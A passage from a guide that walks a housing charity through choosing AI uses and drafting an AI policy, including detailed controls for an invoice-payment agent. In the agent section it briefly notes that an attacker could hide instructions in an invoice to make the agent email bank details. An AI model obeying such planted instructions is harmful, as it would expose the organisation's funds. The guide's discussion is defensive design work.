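Canada's questionnaire fits C because a ranking supports a decision about a person. It fits D badly because most of its points concern people's rights and personal data, and few would reflect an agent's power to move money. None of the three supplies the charity's own numbers, such as how many staff can export the tenant list or how often the chatbot fails on an eviction question, so the charity has to collect them. It can begin with the 300 eviction questions.

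## Choosing which uses to pursue and how to provide them

The trustees know from the risk assessments how much harm each use could do. They still have to decide which uses are worth pursuing, and they record their decisions in a strategy. The charity's strategy has six parts: a purpose, a risk appetite, a ranked list of uses, a budget, measures of success and conditions for stopping.

The purpose should name a problem that would exist without AI. Tenants with a routine question now wait four working days for an answer, and the charity wants to cut that to one. (These and all the charity's figures below are assumptions.) The tenants' chatbot (B) therefore ranks first, because it answers such questions directly. The drafting assistant (A) comes second, since housing officers would use it for longer replies. The payment agent (D) frees time in finance, which would not shorten tenants' wait,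 and the applicant ranking (C) does nothing for tenants. A purpose such as "to become an AI-enabled organisation" would not have helped the trustees rank the four uses, because all of them would have served it equally well.

A high rank doesn't mean that a use may start. If B ranks first but isn't fit to launch, it gets priority for the staff time needed for testing.

*Five Things Boards Need to Get Right with AI* (de Bellefonds and Lukic, 2026), from the consultancy BCG, recommends a few big bets over a dozen pilots. Consultancies sell help with big bets, and a charity can seldom afford one. The warning about pilots still applies, because each pilot needs someone responsible for it, and a person running five will not watch any of them closely.

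### A risk appetite that can rule something out

A risk appetite statement gives no guidance if two managers who disagree about a proposal can both quote it in their favour. The trustees can test a draft by asking which proposal it would require them to turn down. The first two usable statements below are limits the trustees already have.

| Empty statement | Usable statement | What the trustees would turn down |
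|---|---|---|
| "We take a prudent approach to financial risk." | No single event can cost more than €500,000. | The payment agent without a limit at the bank |
| "We are committed to fairness in our use of AI." | No AI output can cost a person a home, a job or an entitlement unless a competent member of staff has checked it. | The applicant ranking, if recruiters read only the top fifth |
| "We have no tolerance for errors." | Up to one routine answer in twenty may be wrong, if the tenant can reach a person the same day. | A chatbot that runs at weekends with nobody on call |

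Managers would soon ignore the last empty statement, even though it looks strict, because it would rule out every use of AI as well as the letters staff write by hand. The usable version states how much error the trustees accept. This is harder to put in writing, but it gives the housing team a limit to test against.

### Four general positions

An employer can prohibit AI, allow named tools, allow any tool with listed exceptions, or require staff to use it. Outright bans are now rare in office work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots. In late 2024, employers encouraged chatbot use for 43% of these workers, allowed it for 21% and prohibited it for 6%. Bans persisted in work that involves sensitive data or requires high accuracy, such as financial advice and law.

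A ban suits an employer that cannot yet judge the risk, or that would suffer badly from a single leak. Samsung Electronics banned tools like ChatGPT in May 2023, just over a month after an engineer reportedly uploaded sensitive information. Fortune (2023) reported that staff who broke the company's security rules risked dismissal. Samsung later said the ban was temporary. Staff can get around a ban by using their own phones and accounts, where the employer can't see them. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) found that even managers with clear restrictions admitted they had limited control over the tools engineers chose.

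Allowing named tools gives staff a lawful alternative under a contract the employer has read. This approach fails if the approved tool is much worse than the one staff have at home, or if approving new tools takes months. Two large companies that began with restrictions now take this approach.

The bank JPMorgan Chase restricted staff use of ChatGPT and, 18 months later, launched its own assistant, LLM Suite, for 60,000 employees, according to OODA Loop's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI*. AI News (2025) reported that LLM Suite had 200,000 daily users by December 2025, though that figure may include people who have access but don't use it every day.

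Samsung relied on in-house models until June 2026, when its consumer devices division let employees use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). The company had first tried outside tools with about 2,500 employees, and it lets staff pick whichever of the three suits their work (Kim, 2026, *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide*). Later that month, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, a coding tool, were extended to all the company's staff in Korea (OpenAI, 2026, *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees*). By August, one of Samsung's chip units was using Claude Code, another coding tool (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung’s chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development*). Samsung has far more engineers than a housing charity and still turned to outside models, so the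 charity has little reason to build its own.

Under the third position, staff may use any tool unless a rule forbids it. Some of the smaller software firms that Khojah and colleagues describe work this way and trust their employees. No one spends time on approvals, and staff find useful tools quickly. But each person has to judge what is confidential, which the child protection worker in Victoria got badly wrong. The employer also has no contract with most of the suppliers.

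Humlum and Vestergaard note that the e-commerce company Shopify has publicly made AI use a baseline expectation of its employees. The argument for requiring AI use is that people who never try a tool can't find out where it helps. However, managers can count logins more easily than they can measure improvements in work, so a caseworker who already writes good letters may run them through the assistant just to be counted as a user. Villalba, DeBellis and Harvey advise against top-level mandates in *Helping developers adopt generative AI*. They write for DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, which has no obvious reason to discourage AI use.

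An employer can also take different positions on different uses. The charity will generally allow named tools, but it will prohibit C and entering tenants' details into personal accounts. It will not require anyone to use AI.

### How the route of access changes the policy

Khojah and colleagues interviewed 11 managers for 30 to 60 minutes each, at 11 software organisations in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and India. Six of the organisations were small or very small and five were large. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and found four arrangements, each with a different main concern in the policy. Several firms had more than one arrangement, so the counts add up to more than 11.

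| Arrangement | Firms | What the policy concentrates on |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots barred from software development | 3 | Which tasks staff may use them for |
| Commercial chatbot without a licence | 4 | Which data staff may enter |
| Commercial chatbot with an enterprise licence | 7 | Which chatbots and settings the firm has approved |
| Open-source model on the firm's own systems | 3 | Who checks the output |

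The three firms that bar AI from software development make cars or work in aviation, where faulty code can kill people. Their staff may use a chatbot for emails but not for work on the code base. These firms prefer licensed or self-hosted chatbots because they want to be able to check what staff typed, though they don't routinely read the records.

Without a licence, an organisation has almost no protection except limits on the data staff can enter. These limits also restrict the tasks they can use a chatbot for. For example, an engineer who may not paste in production code can't ask the chatbot to repair it, but can still ask it to write new code.

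Under an enterprise licence, the firm can require staff to sign in through its own portal and switch off training on their data. A firm that hosts the model can build restrictions into the system. At one aviation company, developers use a version of the chatbot that cannot accept documents, while managers with higher clearance can upload them. Firms that host their own models have less to fear from leaks and put more weight on checking the output, partly because the open-source models of the time wrote weaker code.

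The firms also disagreed about what to keep secret. One aviation company guarded its source code, whereas an eye-tracking company let a coding tool index its code but protected the data it had collected. All the firms treated customer data as sensitive. Three relied on ISO 27001, an information security standard, under which they labelled data by sensitivity.

Only three managers mentioned a formal policy document, and a fourth firm put its policy in the chatbot's terms and conditions. Most firms relied on emails, announcements or word of mouth, sometimes with a single rule against sharing confidential information. Firms enforced the rules mostly through training. An Indian IT company repeats its training every six months, adapts it to each role, and also blocks outside chatbots. Two other firms offered a safer alternative to outside chatbots but hardly promoted it because of the cost. No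 firm's policy covered copyright or what happens to an employee who breaks the rules, because neither problem had come up yet.

Managers at the smaller firms thought their informal rules had caused no misunderstandings. They may be right, but the researchers did not interview the engineers, who would know more about that. Eleven interviews also cannot show which arrangement leads to fewer leaks. The interviews are more useful for checking that a policy fits the tools staff use. For example, when the charity moves staff from personal accounts to a business licence, it needs rules on settings and sign-in as well as a list of forbidden data.

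### What employers have gained so far

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. While 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% both put the effect at 5% of profit or more and called the value significant. These are respondents' own judgements, and it is hard to separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that affected it.

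*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, found even smaller effects, with nine in ten executives reporting no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years, though they expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three. In contrast, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found gains that varied by sector. Forecasts warrant caution. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

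Studies of working time help to explain how individuals can gain while profits barely change. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that people who had used generative AI in the previous week worked 3.8% less time as a result, or 1.4% less across the whole workforce. About half of the users saved almost nothing, a minority saved more than 20%, and a few needed more time. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) had earlier estimated a similar saving of 3% in Denmark.

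In a 37-hour week, 3.8% is about 1.4 hours. Across the charity's 400 staff, a saving of 1.4% would equal the hours of five or six full-time employees. But no budget would fall by that amount, because the saved time would be spread in minutes across 400 people's weeks. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and could rule out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours. AI also creates work, and 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved reviewing output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

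Evidence from software development is stronger but mixed. In three randomised trials with 4,867 engineers, those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more code changes, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work, including one experiment in which developers finished a set task 55.8% faster with AI and another in which AI slowed experienced developers down. In its own survey of 204 practitioners, most organisations had no objective measure of productivity. Counting code changes can also mislead, since DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI made delivery both faster and less stable.

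Models have improved a great deal since much of this research was done. The Danish data end in December 2024, and the coding trials are at least as old. But McKinsey's flat profit figure is recent, so better models have not been enough to raise most organisations' profits.

One possible reason is that organisations add AI to old ways of working. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's most successful group had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. However, McKinsey selected the 92 respondents in that group because they reported success, and prosperous companies can more easily afford a redesign, so the comparison cannot prove that redesign caused the gains. Redesign still matters for B, because the chatbot will save the housing team nothing if it keeps answering every question by phone.

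### Whether encouragement or a policy increases use

Danish workers used chatbots more when their employers took steps to support them. The figures in the table compare workers with similar characteristics in the same occupation.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the steps below | 41% |
| Provided an enterprise chatbot | 57% |
| Provided training | 69% |
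| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use rose from 7% with no initiative to 18% with encouragement alone and 28% with all three. Humlum and Vestergaard call these results descriptive, although the pattern held when they adjusted for each firm's age, size and productivity. Some employers may have encouraged chatbots because their staff already liked them. The first row matters most to an employer that has done nothing, because two in five exposed workers at such workplaces had used a chatbot anyway.

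Presentations about AI policy cite a much larger number. Google Cloud tells customers that organizations with clear acceptable-use policies "see a 451% increase in AI adoption". The figure comes from Villalba and colleagues, who analysed 1,000 survey responses from developers and people in similar roles. Respondents estimated how much of their team's work AI had supported over three months, and rated how far their organisation had adopted various strategies, including such a policy. The 451% figure compares teams whose organisations had not adopted a policy at all with teams whose organisations had adopted one thoroughly.

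An increase of 451% means 5.5 times as much. A team with AI support for 5% of its work would rise to about 28%. But a team that started above 18% would pass 100%, so the figure cannot apply to teams that already use AI heavily.

It is also a correlation. The analysis allowed for organisation size, industry, experience with AI and the other strategies, but heavy use may still come first and lead the employer to write a policy. An enthusiastic head of engineering may also be responsible for both the policy and the tools and training that increase use. The same person also answered both questions, and a developer who uses AI every day is more likely to have read the policy than a colleague who avoids AI. Villalba and colleagues report much uncertainty about guidelines on security or on when to use AI, which may reduce use in the short term.

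The charity should therefore not expect a document to multiply its use of AI, and more use is not its aim. A clear policy could succeed by stopping people from using AI on tenants' medical letters.

### Depending on a supplier

De Bellefonds and Lukic advise boards to look for "one-way doors", decisions that lock a company into one supplier or design, and to ask what it would take to reopen them. JPMorgan made LLM Suite a gateway to outside models so that the bank could switch between them (InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street’s AI productivity war*). Samsung has three suppliers for its consumer devices division.

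For a charity, a second supplier means another contract to review, another set of settings to check and more training, so it is better off with one supplier for each use that it can leave easily. It can pay monthly for A and keep its standard letters and instructions in its own files. For B, the housing team should keep the approved answers in its own document, which the charity could load into another product. For D, finance staff need to process some invoices by hand every month so that they can take over if the agent stops.

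Prices can also change after staff come to rely on a tool. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The price per unit of text has fallen, but the amount organisations process has grown faster, so a contract that charges by use needs a monthly cap.

In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the functions itself with AI coding tools. The charity has no developers to maintain any software it built, and if it developed its own chatbot, it would probably take on a provider's duties under the EU AI Act.

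### The decisions on the four uses

In December the trustees put off B and D until 14 April 2027. Suppose the evidence they asked for has arrived by then, and they decide as follows.

A goes ahead. The charity offers business licences to 200 staff in two waves of 100, three months apart, and draws lots for the order. It can then compare how long people with the assistant and people still waiting for it take to draft letters, which is better evidence than asking users whether they feel faster. If drafting times typically vary by 30% between people, the charity could reliably detect a difference of about 12% with groups of 100, but could miss one of 3.8%.

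The charity runs B as a limited trial. The other housing association's chatbot answered 193 of 200 questions correctly and passed all 300 eviction questions to a person. That meets the trustees' standard, but the charity's own tenants may ask different things or prefer to phone. The supplier agrees to a six-month trial on monthly terms instead of the €60,000 contract. The trial covers questions about repairs and rent dates from 500 homes during office hours. At the assumed rate of 10,000 questions a year from 5,000 homes, the charity can expect about 500 questions during the trial. If the error rate matches the other association's, 17 or 18 answers will be wrong. Staff can read every conversation and correct the mistakes.

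The trustees refuse C until 1 March 2028. If each of the 1,500 applications takes six minutes to read, recruiters spend 150 hours a year on them. Reading only the top fifth of the ranking would save 120 of those hours, but that is outside the charity's risk appetite. If recruiters read every application, the ranking saves almost no time, and the charity must still complete a data protection assessment, notify applicants and test for bias. By March 2028 the high-risk duties will have applied for three months, and the supplier should be able to say whether its product falls under them. The trustees will reconsider only if the supplier provides bias results for applicants like the charity's and the personnel team can name a benefit that C would have even with recruiters reading every application. They add these reasons to C's entry in the inventory.

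D goes ahead with the payment limits from its risk assessment, now that the supplier has shown that the agent cannot pay anyone without a named person's approval. The charity pays 12,000 invoices a year averaging €500, or about €24,000 each working day, so the bank's daily cap of €40,000 leaves room for busy days. Finance staff pay larger bills, such as one for a new roof, by hand.

| Rank | Use | Decision | Measure of success | Condition for stopping |
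|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **B.** Tenants' chatbot | Six-month trial in 500 homes | Tenants in the trial get an answer within one working day | It answers an eviction question itself, or gives more than 25 wrong answers during the trial |
| 2 | **A.** Drafting assistant | Go ahead | The first wave drafts letters at least 12% faster, with no more corrections | No clear difference after three months, in which case the charity does not buy the second wave |
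| 3 | **D.** Payment agent | Go ahead with limits | Finance spends a third less time on each invoice | Any payment without approval, or approvers miss more than one in ten planted false invoices |
| 4 | **C.** Applicant ranking | Refused until 1 March 2028 | None yet | Not in use |

The limit of 25 wrong answers covers the whole trial because a monthly count, based on only about 80 questions, would rise and fall by chance. The eviction condition needs no allowance for chance because a single wrong deadline could cause someone to lose their home.

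For the first year, the trustees cap new spending on licences, contracts and outside advice at €150,000 and ask each owner to record the staff hours spent on checking. If the money runs short, they delay D first, because a delay in the finance office does not keep any tenant waiting for an answer.

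## What the policy says, clause by clause

Once the trustees have chosen their uses of AI in April 2027, the head of operations has to turn them into rules for 400 people. A rule is precise enough if two employees in different teams would do the same thing after reading it. "Use AI responsibly" fails this test because a caseworker who pastes a tenant's file into a chatbot and a colleague who refuses to use a chatbot can both believe they are following it.

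The head of operations can draw on published examples. Socitm, a membership body for people who run technology in UK local government, publishes a 17-section template for councils to adapt. The Australian Government sets out six practices for organisations new to AI. New York City's schools have published the interim rules that apply during their moratorium, a real policy to compare with the two models.

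| | Socitm template | Australian Government guidance | New York City schools' interim rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Clauses with gaps to fill in | Actions to take first and later | Rules in force |
| AI covered | Generative AI | All AI systems | Generative AI |
| What it adds | Duties for 14 groups of people, a sample disclosure note, a clause on environmental impact | A register of every AI system, and a fallback for each critical function | Exemptions written into the rules, and a date for reconsidering them |
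| Limits for the charity | Little on agents, and several roles a small employer doesn't have | Almost no wording to copy | Written for classrooms |

The charity borrows from all three. Its sample clauses below are invented, like its figures.

### Scope and approved tools

A scope clause defines who must follow the policy and which software counts as AI. Socitm includes elected members, contractors, suppliers and anyone who uses their own device for work. It covers only generative AI, but notes that predictive AI and agents may need additional controls. If the charity copied this definition, its policy would leave out the applicant ranking (C), the only one of its four uses that is high-risk under the EU AI Act.

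The drafter also has to choose between a legal definition of AI and an everyday one. The AI Act's definition depends largely on whether a system "infers" how to generate its outputs, a test that a caseworker can't apply. The charity uses everyday words for staff and leaves the legal test to the head of operations. "This policy applies to the use of AI technologies" would be shorter than the following clause, but staff wouldn't know what it covered.

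> This policy covers employees, trustees, volunteers, agency staff and contractors when they use AI for our work, on any device. AI means software that writes or creates content, ranks or scores people, or takes actions for us. This includes AI functions in software we already have, but not spell-checkers. You may read the AI summary at the top of a web search, but you must open the source page before you rely on it.

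The last sentence spares staff the difficulty that Los Angeles schools created by telling students not to interact with summaries that appear by default.

A list of approved tools keeps staff from sending data to suppliers whose terms nobody at the charity has read. Socitm sorts tools into five groups, from public chatbots to open-source models that a council runs itself, and presumes any unlisted tool is unauthorised. The charity should copy that default, because a list of banned products could not keep up with new ones. It should drop the advice that staff may use public tools "with caution", which each reader will interpret differently.

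The drafter must also decide whether to put the list in the policy itself. If the list is there, the trustees have to vote whenever a supplier renames a product. The charity keeps it on the intranet instead:

> Use only the tools on the AI list, and only for the purposes shown there. If you want to use another tool, ask the head of operations, who will reply within two working days. Treat a new AI button in familiar software as a new tool.

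Socitm asks that such requests state the tool, its purpose, the kind of data, the expected output and what will happen to it. An employee can give all five details in a short email.

### Data classes and tools

Socitm forbids staff to enter personal, confidential or sensitive information into an AI tool unless someone has explicitly authorised it. This rule is safe, but a caseworker can't tell from it whether she may paste in a particular letter.

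The template is also inconsistent about data protection impact assessments. It describes one as a legal requirement for generative AI in the duties of purchasing staff, but a later section exempts projects that involve no personal data. The exemption is closer to the GDPR's test.

The charity instead sorts its information into four classes:

- **Open:** anything it has published or would be content to publish, such as a leaflet or a notice about lift repairs.
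- **Internal:** draft budgets, procedures and minutes that identify nobody.
- **Personal:** anything about a person whom a reader could identify, even without a name.
- **Restricted:** health, violence, children, criminal allegations, legal advice, bank details and passwords.

The table shows where each class may go, provided the charity has completed an impact assessment for the drafting assistant and has a data processing contract with each supplier whose tool handles personal data.

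| Class | Personal account | Drafting assistant (A) | AI function in other software | Tenants' chatbot (B) | Payment agent (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Yes | Yes, if on the AI list | Yes, after the head of housing approves the text | Yes |
| Internal | No | Yes | Only if the list allows it | No | Purchase orders only |
| Personal | No | Only the details the letter needs, and never job applications | Only if the list allows it | Staff load none, but tenants may type their own | Names and addresses on invoices |
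| Restricted | No | No | No | Staff load none, and the chatbot passes the tenant to a person | Suppliers' bank details, which it can read but not change |

Two cells show why a single ban on restricted data would not work. The payment agent needs suppliers' bank details to do its job, so it needs a narrow permission that no other tool has. The charity also can't stop a tenant from telling the chatbot about an illness, so the rule for B covers what the chatbot does with that information.

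With more classes, the charity could write more specific rules, but staff would make more sorting errors. Four is probably the most that people will remember. Under the policy, anyone who can't decide between two classes should use the stricter one and ask the head of operations afterwards.

### Permitted uses, forbidden uses and checks

A list of permitted uses helps employees who would otherwise avoid AI for fear of breaking a rule. Socitm permits drafting, summarising, writing code, generating ideas and translating text into plain English. It also permits "automating repetitive tasks", which could mean tidying a spreadsheet or paying 12,000 invoices a year. An entry this broad can undo limits set elsewhere in the policy.

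The list of forbidden uses has a similar weakness. Socitm tells staff not to rely on generative AI for critical decisions "without human oversight". A manager who glances at a ranked list before inviting the top ten could say that he provided the oversight. The charity names the decisions instead:

> Don't use AI to rank, score, shortlist or summarise job applicants. Don't use it to decide who gets a home, whose repair comes first or whether to act on rent arrears. Don't use it to write a notice to leave or a court document; use the fixed text in the housing system instead.

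The ban on summaries addresses two risks, though it may look excessive because a summary isn't a decision. A recruiter who reads only summaries won't see what the model left out, and if the practice spread, the charity might become the provider of a high-risk system.

The drafter can require the same checks on every output or vary them with the possible harm. Socitm wants staff to verify every output for accuracy, fairness, bias and appropriateness before using it. Staff won't do that for an email about a room booking, and people who ignore a rule in trivial cases may also ignore it in serious ones. Later in its template, Socitm accepts that people can't always review every output of an automated system in real time.

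The charity asks for a narrower check that a colleague could repeat:

> Before you send a letter that AI helped to write, check each name, date, amount and legal reference against the tenant's file or the original source. You are as responsible for the letter as if you had written it yourself.

### Telling tenants and colleagues

Socitm makes disclosure proportionate to impact. People need to know they are dealing with AI to judge how far to trust it, but they stop noticing a label that appears on every letter. Chatbots and other public-facing services must disclose that they use AI, explain what it can and can't do, and offer a way to reach a person. Routine emails and internal documents normally need no label, as long as the organisation is open about its use of AI in general, for example on a web page.

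The template's sample note for documents says that the author has reviewed the AI-generated content for accuracy. If an office adds this note automatically, it will eventually send a letter that nobody has reviewed, and the note will be false.

For the chatbot, "AI may be used in this service" would leave a tenant unsure whether a person is typing. The charity puts this at the top of the window:

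> You are chatting with an AI assistant. It can answer questions about repairs and rent dates. For anything else, or to talk to a person, press "Call me" or ring the housing team.

Organisations often forget that colleagues, too, need to be told about unchecked AI text. A manager who signs off a report needs to know that a fluent paragraph may contain an invented fact. The charity therefore requires staff to write "AI draft, not checked" at the top of any unchecked AI text they pass on, and to remove the label once they have checked it. Text that its author has checked needs no label inside the charity.

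### Records, and two American court cases

A tenant may complain about a letter a year after receiving it, and the charity will need to know how the caseworker produced it. But a thief could steal any stored conversation, a court could demand it, or a tenant could request it under data protection law. Socitm says that routine, low-risk work does not normally need detailed logs, while sensitive uses need records of details such as prompts, outputs, times and edits. It then says that users must document their use but does not repeat this distinction, so a careful employee could read it as an order to log everything.

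A supplier may keep a conversation for longer than the user's deletion settings specify. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations under that order ended in September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld this in January 2026.

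The people who wrote those conversations were not parties to the case. Even a small employer paying for Team, a business plan, could have had its deleted conversations preserved. The charity's buyer should ask the supplier how long it keeps data under the exact plan on offer.

The other ruling, *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), concerns legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff held that documents a fraud defendant had drafted with a consumer version of the chatbot Claude were not privileged. Heppner had used it to work on his defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the supplier's terms gave users no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and that the lawyers had not directed him to use it. The ruling does not bind an Irish court, and a business account used on a solicitor's instructions might be treated differently. But privilege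 in Ireland also depends on confidentiality, so a housing manager preparing for a dispute should not risk losing it by using a chatbot.

"Keep appropriate records of AI use" would help nobody with either problem. The charity writes:

> Save the final letter in the tenant's file. The drafting assistant deletes conversations after 90 days. If a complaint, claim or investigation begins, don't delete anything connected with it, and tell the head of operations so we can stop the automatic deletion. Don't discuss a legal dispute with any AI tool unless our solicitor has told you to.

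The charity keeps chatbot conversations for a year and the payment agent's log for as long as it keeps the invoices. It keeps these records longer because nobody drafts and saves a final letter in either case.

### Copyright and purchases

Socitm tells users to follow copyright law and not to generate material that infringes someone's rights. An employee looking at a picture of a smiling family cannot tell whether it closely resembles an illustrator's work. She does know what she typed and what she uploaded, so the charity regulates those:

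> Don't ask AI to imitate a named artist, writer or brand. Don't upload a report, photograph or book unless we own it or its licence allows this. Ask the head of operations before using AI for a logo or anything else we would want to stop others from copying.

The clause removes the most obvious causes of accidental copying and leaves a record of reasonable care, though it can't rule out an accidental copy. Banning AI images altogether would be simpler to enforce, but the charity's newsletter has no budget for an illustrator.

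Many organisations require approval for purchases above a certain price. Such a rule would miss a free add-on that reads everyone's calendar, or an AI function that arrives in an update. The charity therefore applies its rule to the function, whatever it costs. Socitm gives buyers a useful list of subjects for the contract, including independent audits, copyright, liability and how to leave the supplier. It also wants suppliers to announce material changes to their models or data. The Australian Government tells buyers to ask for proof that the system has been properly tested.

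A clause that requires "appropriate due diligence" leaves the buyer to decide how much that is. The charity is more specific:

> Nobody buys, renews or switches on an AI function, even a free one, before the head of operations has the supplier's written answers to our standard questions and the results of tests on work like ours. The contract must cap monthly charges, forbid the supplier from training on our data, and require it to give us 30 days' notice of changes to AI functions and return our data when we leave.

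A charity has little power to negotiate with a large software company, which may refuse to change its terms. The owner then has to choose between another product and an exception.

### Rules for agents

The policy needs separate clauses for agents because they can act, for example by making a payment, before anyone checks their output. Many employers have given agents authority without the means to control it. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics. Agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of organisations, start financial transactions at 21%, and sign and execute contracts at 19%. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, and 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately.

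Almost every respondent (99%) reported at least one problem or near miss in the previous year that needed intervention. EY did not assess severity, so that figure may include many trivial errors. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full set of controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest. Only about 105 respondents (6% of 1,754) had the full set of controls, and not all of them had seen an incorrect action. An organisation without monitoring may also fail to notice some of its failures. EY sells advice on AI governance. As EconoTimes points out, the survey can't show that the controls caused the savings reported by organisations that had them.

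The 105 or so were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54% against 33%). Better controls may justify that confidence, but an employer that adds them and then stops requiring approval could face as much risk as before.

The fullest public guidance on agents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published in January. IMDA updated it to version 1.5 on 20 May, adding case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Automation bias is people's tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well before.

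The January edition separates what an agent may do from how freely it decides when and how to do it. An agent that can only read a database is safer than one that can change it, and an agent that follows a written procedure is more predictable than one that plans its own steps. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement:

| Arrangement | What it would mean for the charity's invoices |
|---|---|
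| The agent proposes and a person operates | A finance officer approves every step, including each match between invoice and order |
| The agent and a person collaborate | The agent matches invoices alone but needs approval before each payment |
| The agent operates and a person approves | It needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount |
| The agent operates and a person observes | It pays without approval, and somebody audits the payments later |

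The trustees chose the second arrangement when they required a named person's approval for every payment. Under the third, if nine in ten of the 12,000 invoices were for less than €1,000 and needed no approval, the finance team would have only 1,200 a year to approve. But a criminal who learned the threshold could submit 40 invoices a day for €999 each, which total €39,960 and fall within the bank's daily limit of €40,000. Over the five working days between reconciliations, the charity could lose almost €200,000 without anyone approving a payment. The amount at risk is the same as before, but under the second arrangement the criminal also has to deceive an approver.

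"Staff must supervise agents appropriately" would settle none of this. The charity's agent clause has seven parts, written here for D.

| Part | Rule for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Identity | It has its own login, which no person uses. |
| Permissions | It can read invoices, purchase orders and supplier records, and prepare a payment. It cannot add a supplier, change bank details or send email. |
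| Spending | The bank refuses more than €40,000 a day from the agent's account. |
| Approval | A named finance officer approves each payment, and two people approve any above €1,000. |
| Log | The system records each document the agent opens, each action it attempts and each approval, in a file the agent cannot change. |
| Stopping | Anyone in the finance team may disable the login at once, without asking. Only the head of finance may restart it. |
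| Answerable person | The head of finance answers for everything the agent does, and the deputy does so during absences. |

A separate identity makes the log useful. If the agent used a finance officer's login, the log wouldn't show which of them had prepared a false payment. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and recording whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. It admits that current login systems don't work well for an agent that serves several people with different permissions. The charity avoids that problem by giving D one job for one team.

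IMDA suggests that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A finance officer who can't add a supplier therefore can't have the agent do it. The agent should also have only the tools its task requires. D doesn't need an email account, so it has none and can't email bank details to an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual behaviour. It warns against showing approvers long logs or raw data. The charity's approval screen shows the supplier, the amount, the matching order and anything that has changed since the last invoice. If a roofer who normally bills €400 asks for €4,000, the officer sees both figures side by side. Automatic alerts cover activity that approvers don't see, such as the agent repeatedly trying to open a folder it isn't allowed to access.

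The finance team should practise the whole sequence for stopping the agent twice a year, because an untested procedure is unreliable. Disabling the login prevents new payments but may not recall one already in the bank's queue, so the team also needs the bank's number. Anyone on the team may stop the agent, because an unnecessary halt wastes an afternoon, whereas waiting for a manager could cost €40,000.

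Socitm says much less about agents, but it allows periodic checks for lower-risk or high-volume uses. For higher-risk uses, it asks for testing, ways to override the AI and closer monitoring. Checking a sample afterwards might suit an agent that sorts incoming post, but if an agent makes payments, the finance team would find a false invoice only after the money had gone.

Mistakes can spread when several agents work together, because each passes its output to the next. IMDA gives the example of a false stock figure from one agent leading others to order too much or too little. If the charity later adds an agent that orders repairs and passes the bills to D, the bill for an invented repair could arrive with a matching order, and the finance officer would have little reason to question it. The policy could require someone in the housing team to confirm each repair before D receives the bill.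 It could also have one agent check the others, but the head of finance would stay responsible for the payments because software cannot answer to the trustees.

### Exceptions, mistakes and consequences

If a policy allows no exceptions, people with a good reason to depart from it will do so quietly. New York City wrote one exemption into its rules, for students with disabilities who need assistive technology. The charity also exempts employees who rely on AI dictation or a screen reader, so that they don't have to ask permission repeatedly. It considers other requests individually. Many policies include only the words "unless authorised", without specifying who can authorise an exception or for how long.

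> The head of operations may allow an exception in writing for up to three months, stating the purpose, the data and the end date. If the head of operations asks for the exception, a second person decides. Nobody may allow an exception to the rules on ranking applicants, eviction questions or approval of payments.

On mistakes, the charity needs to hear quickly, because it may have only 72 hours to notify the data protection regulator of a breach. Socitm tells users to report concerns and violations immediately, and soon afterwards warns that non-compliance may lead to disciplinary action. An employee who has just pasted a medical letter into the wrong window will notice the warning. The drafter has to decide whether prompt reports or the power to punish every breach matters more, and the charity chooses reports:

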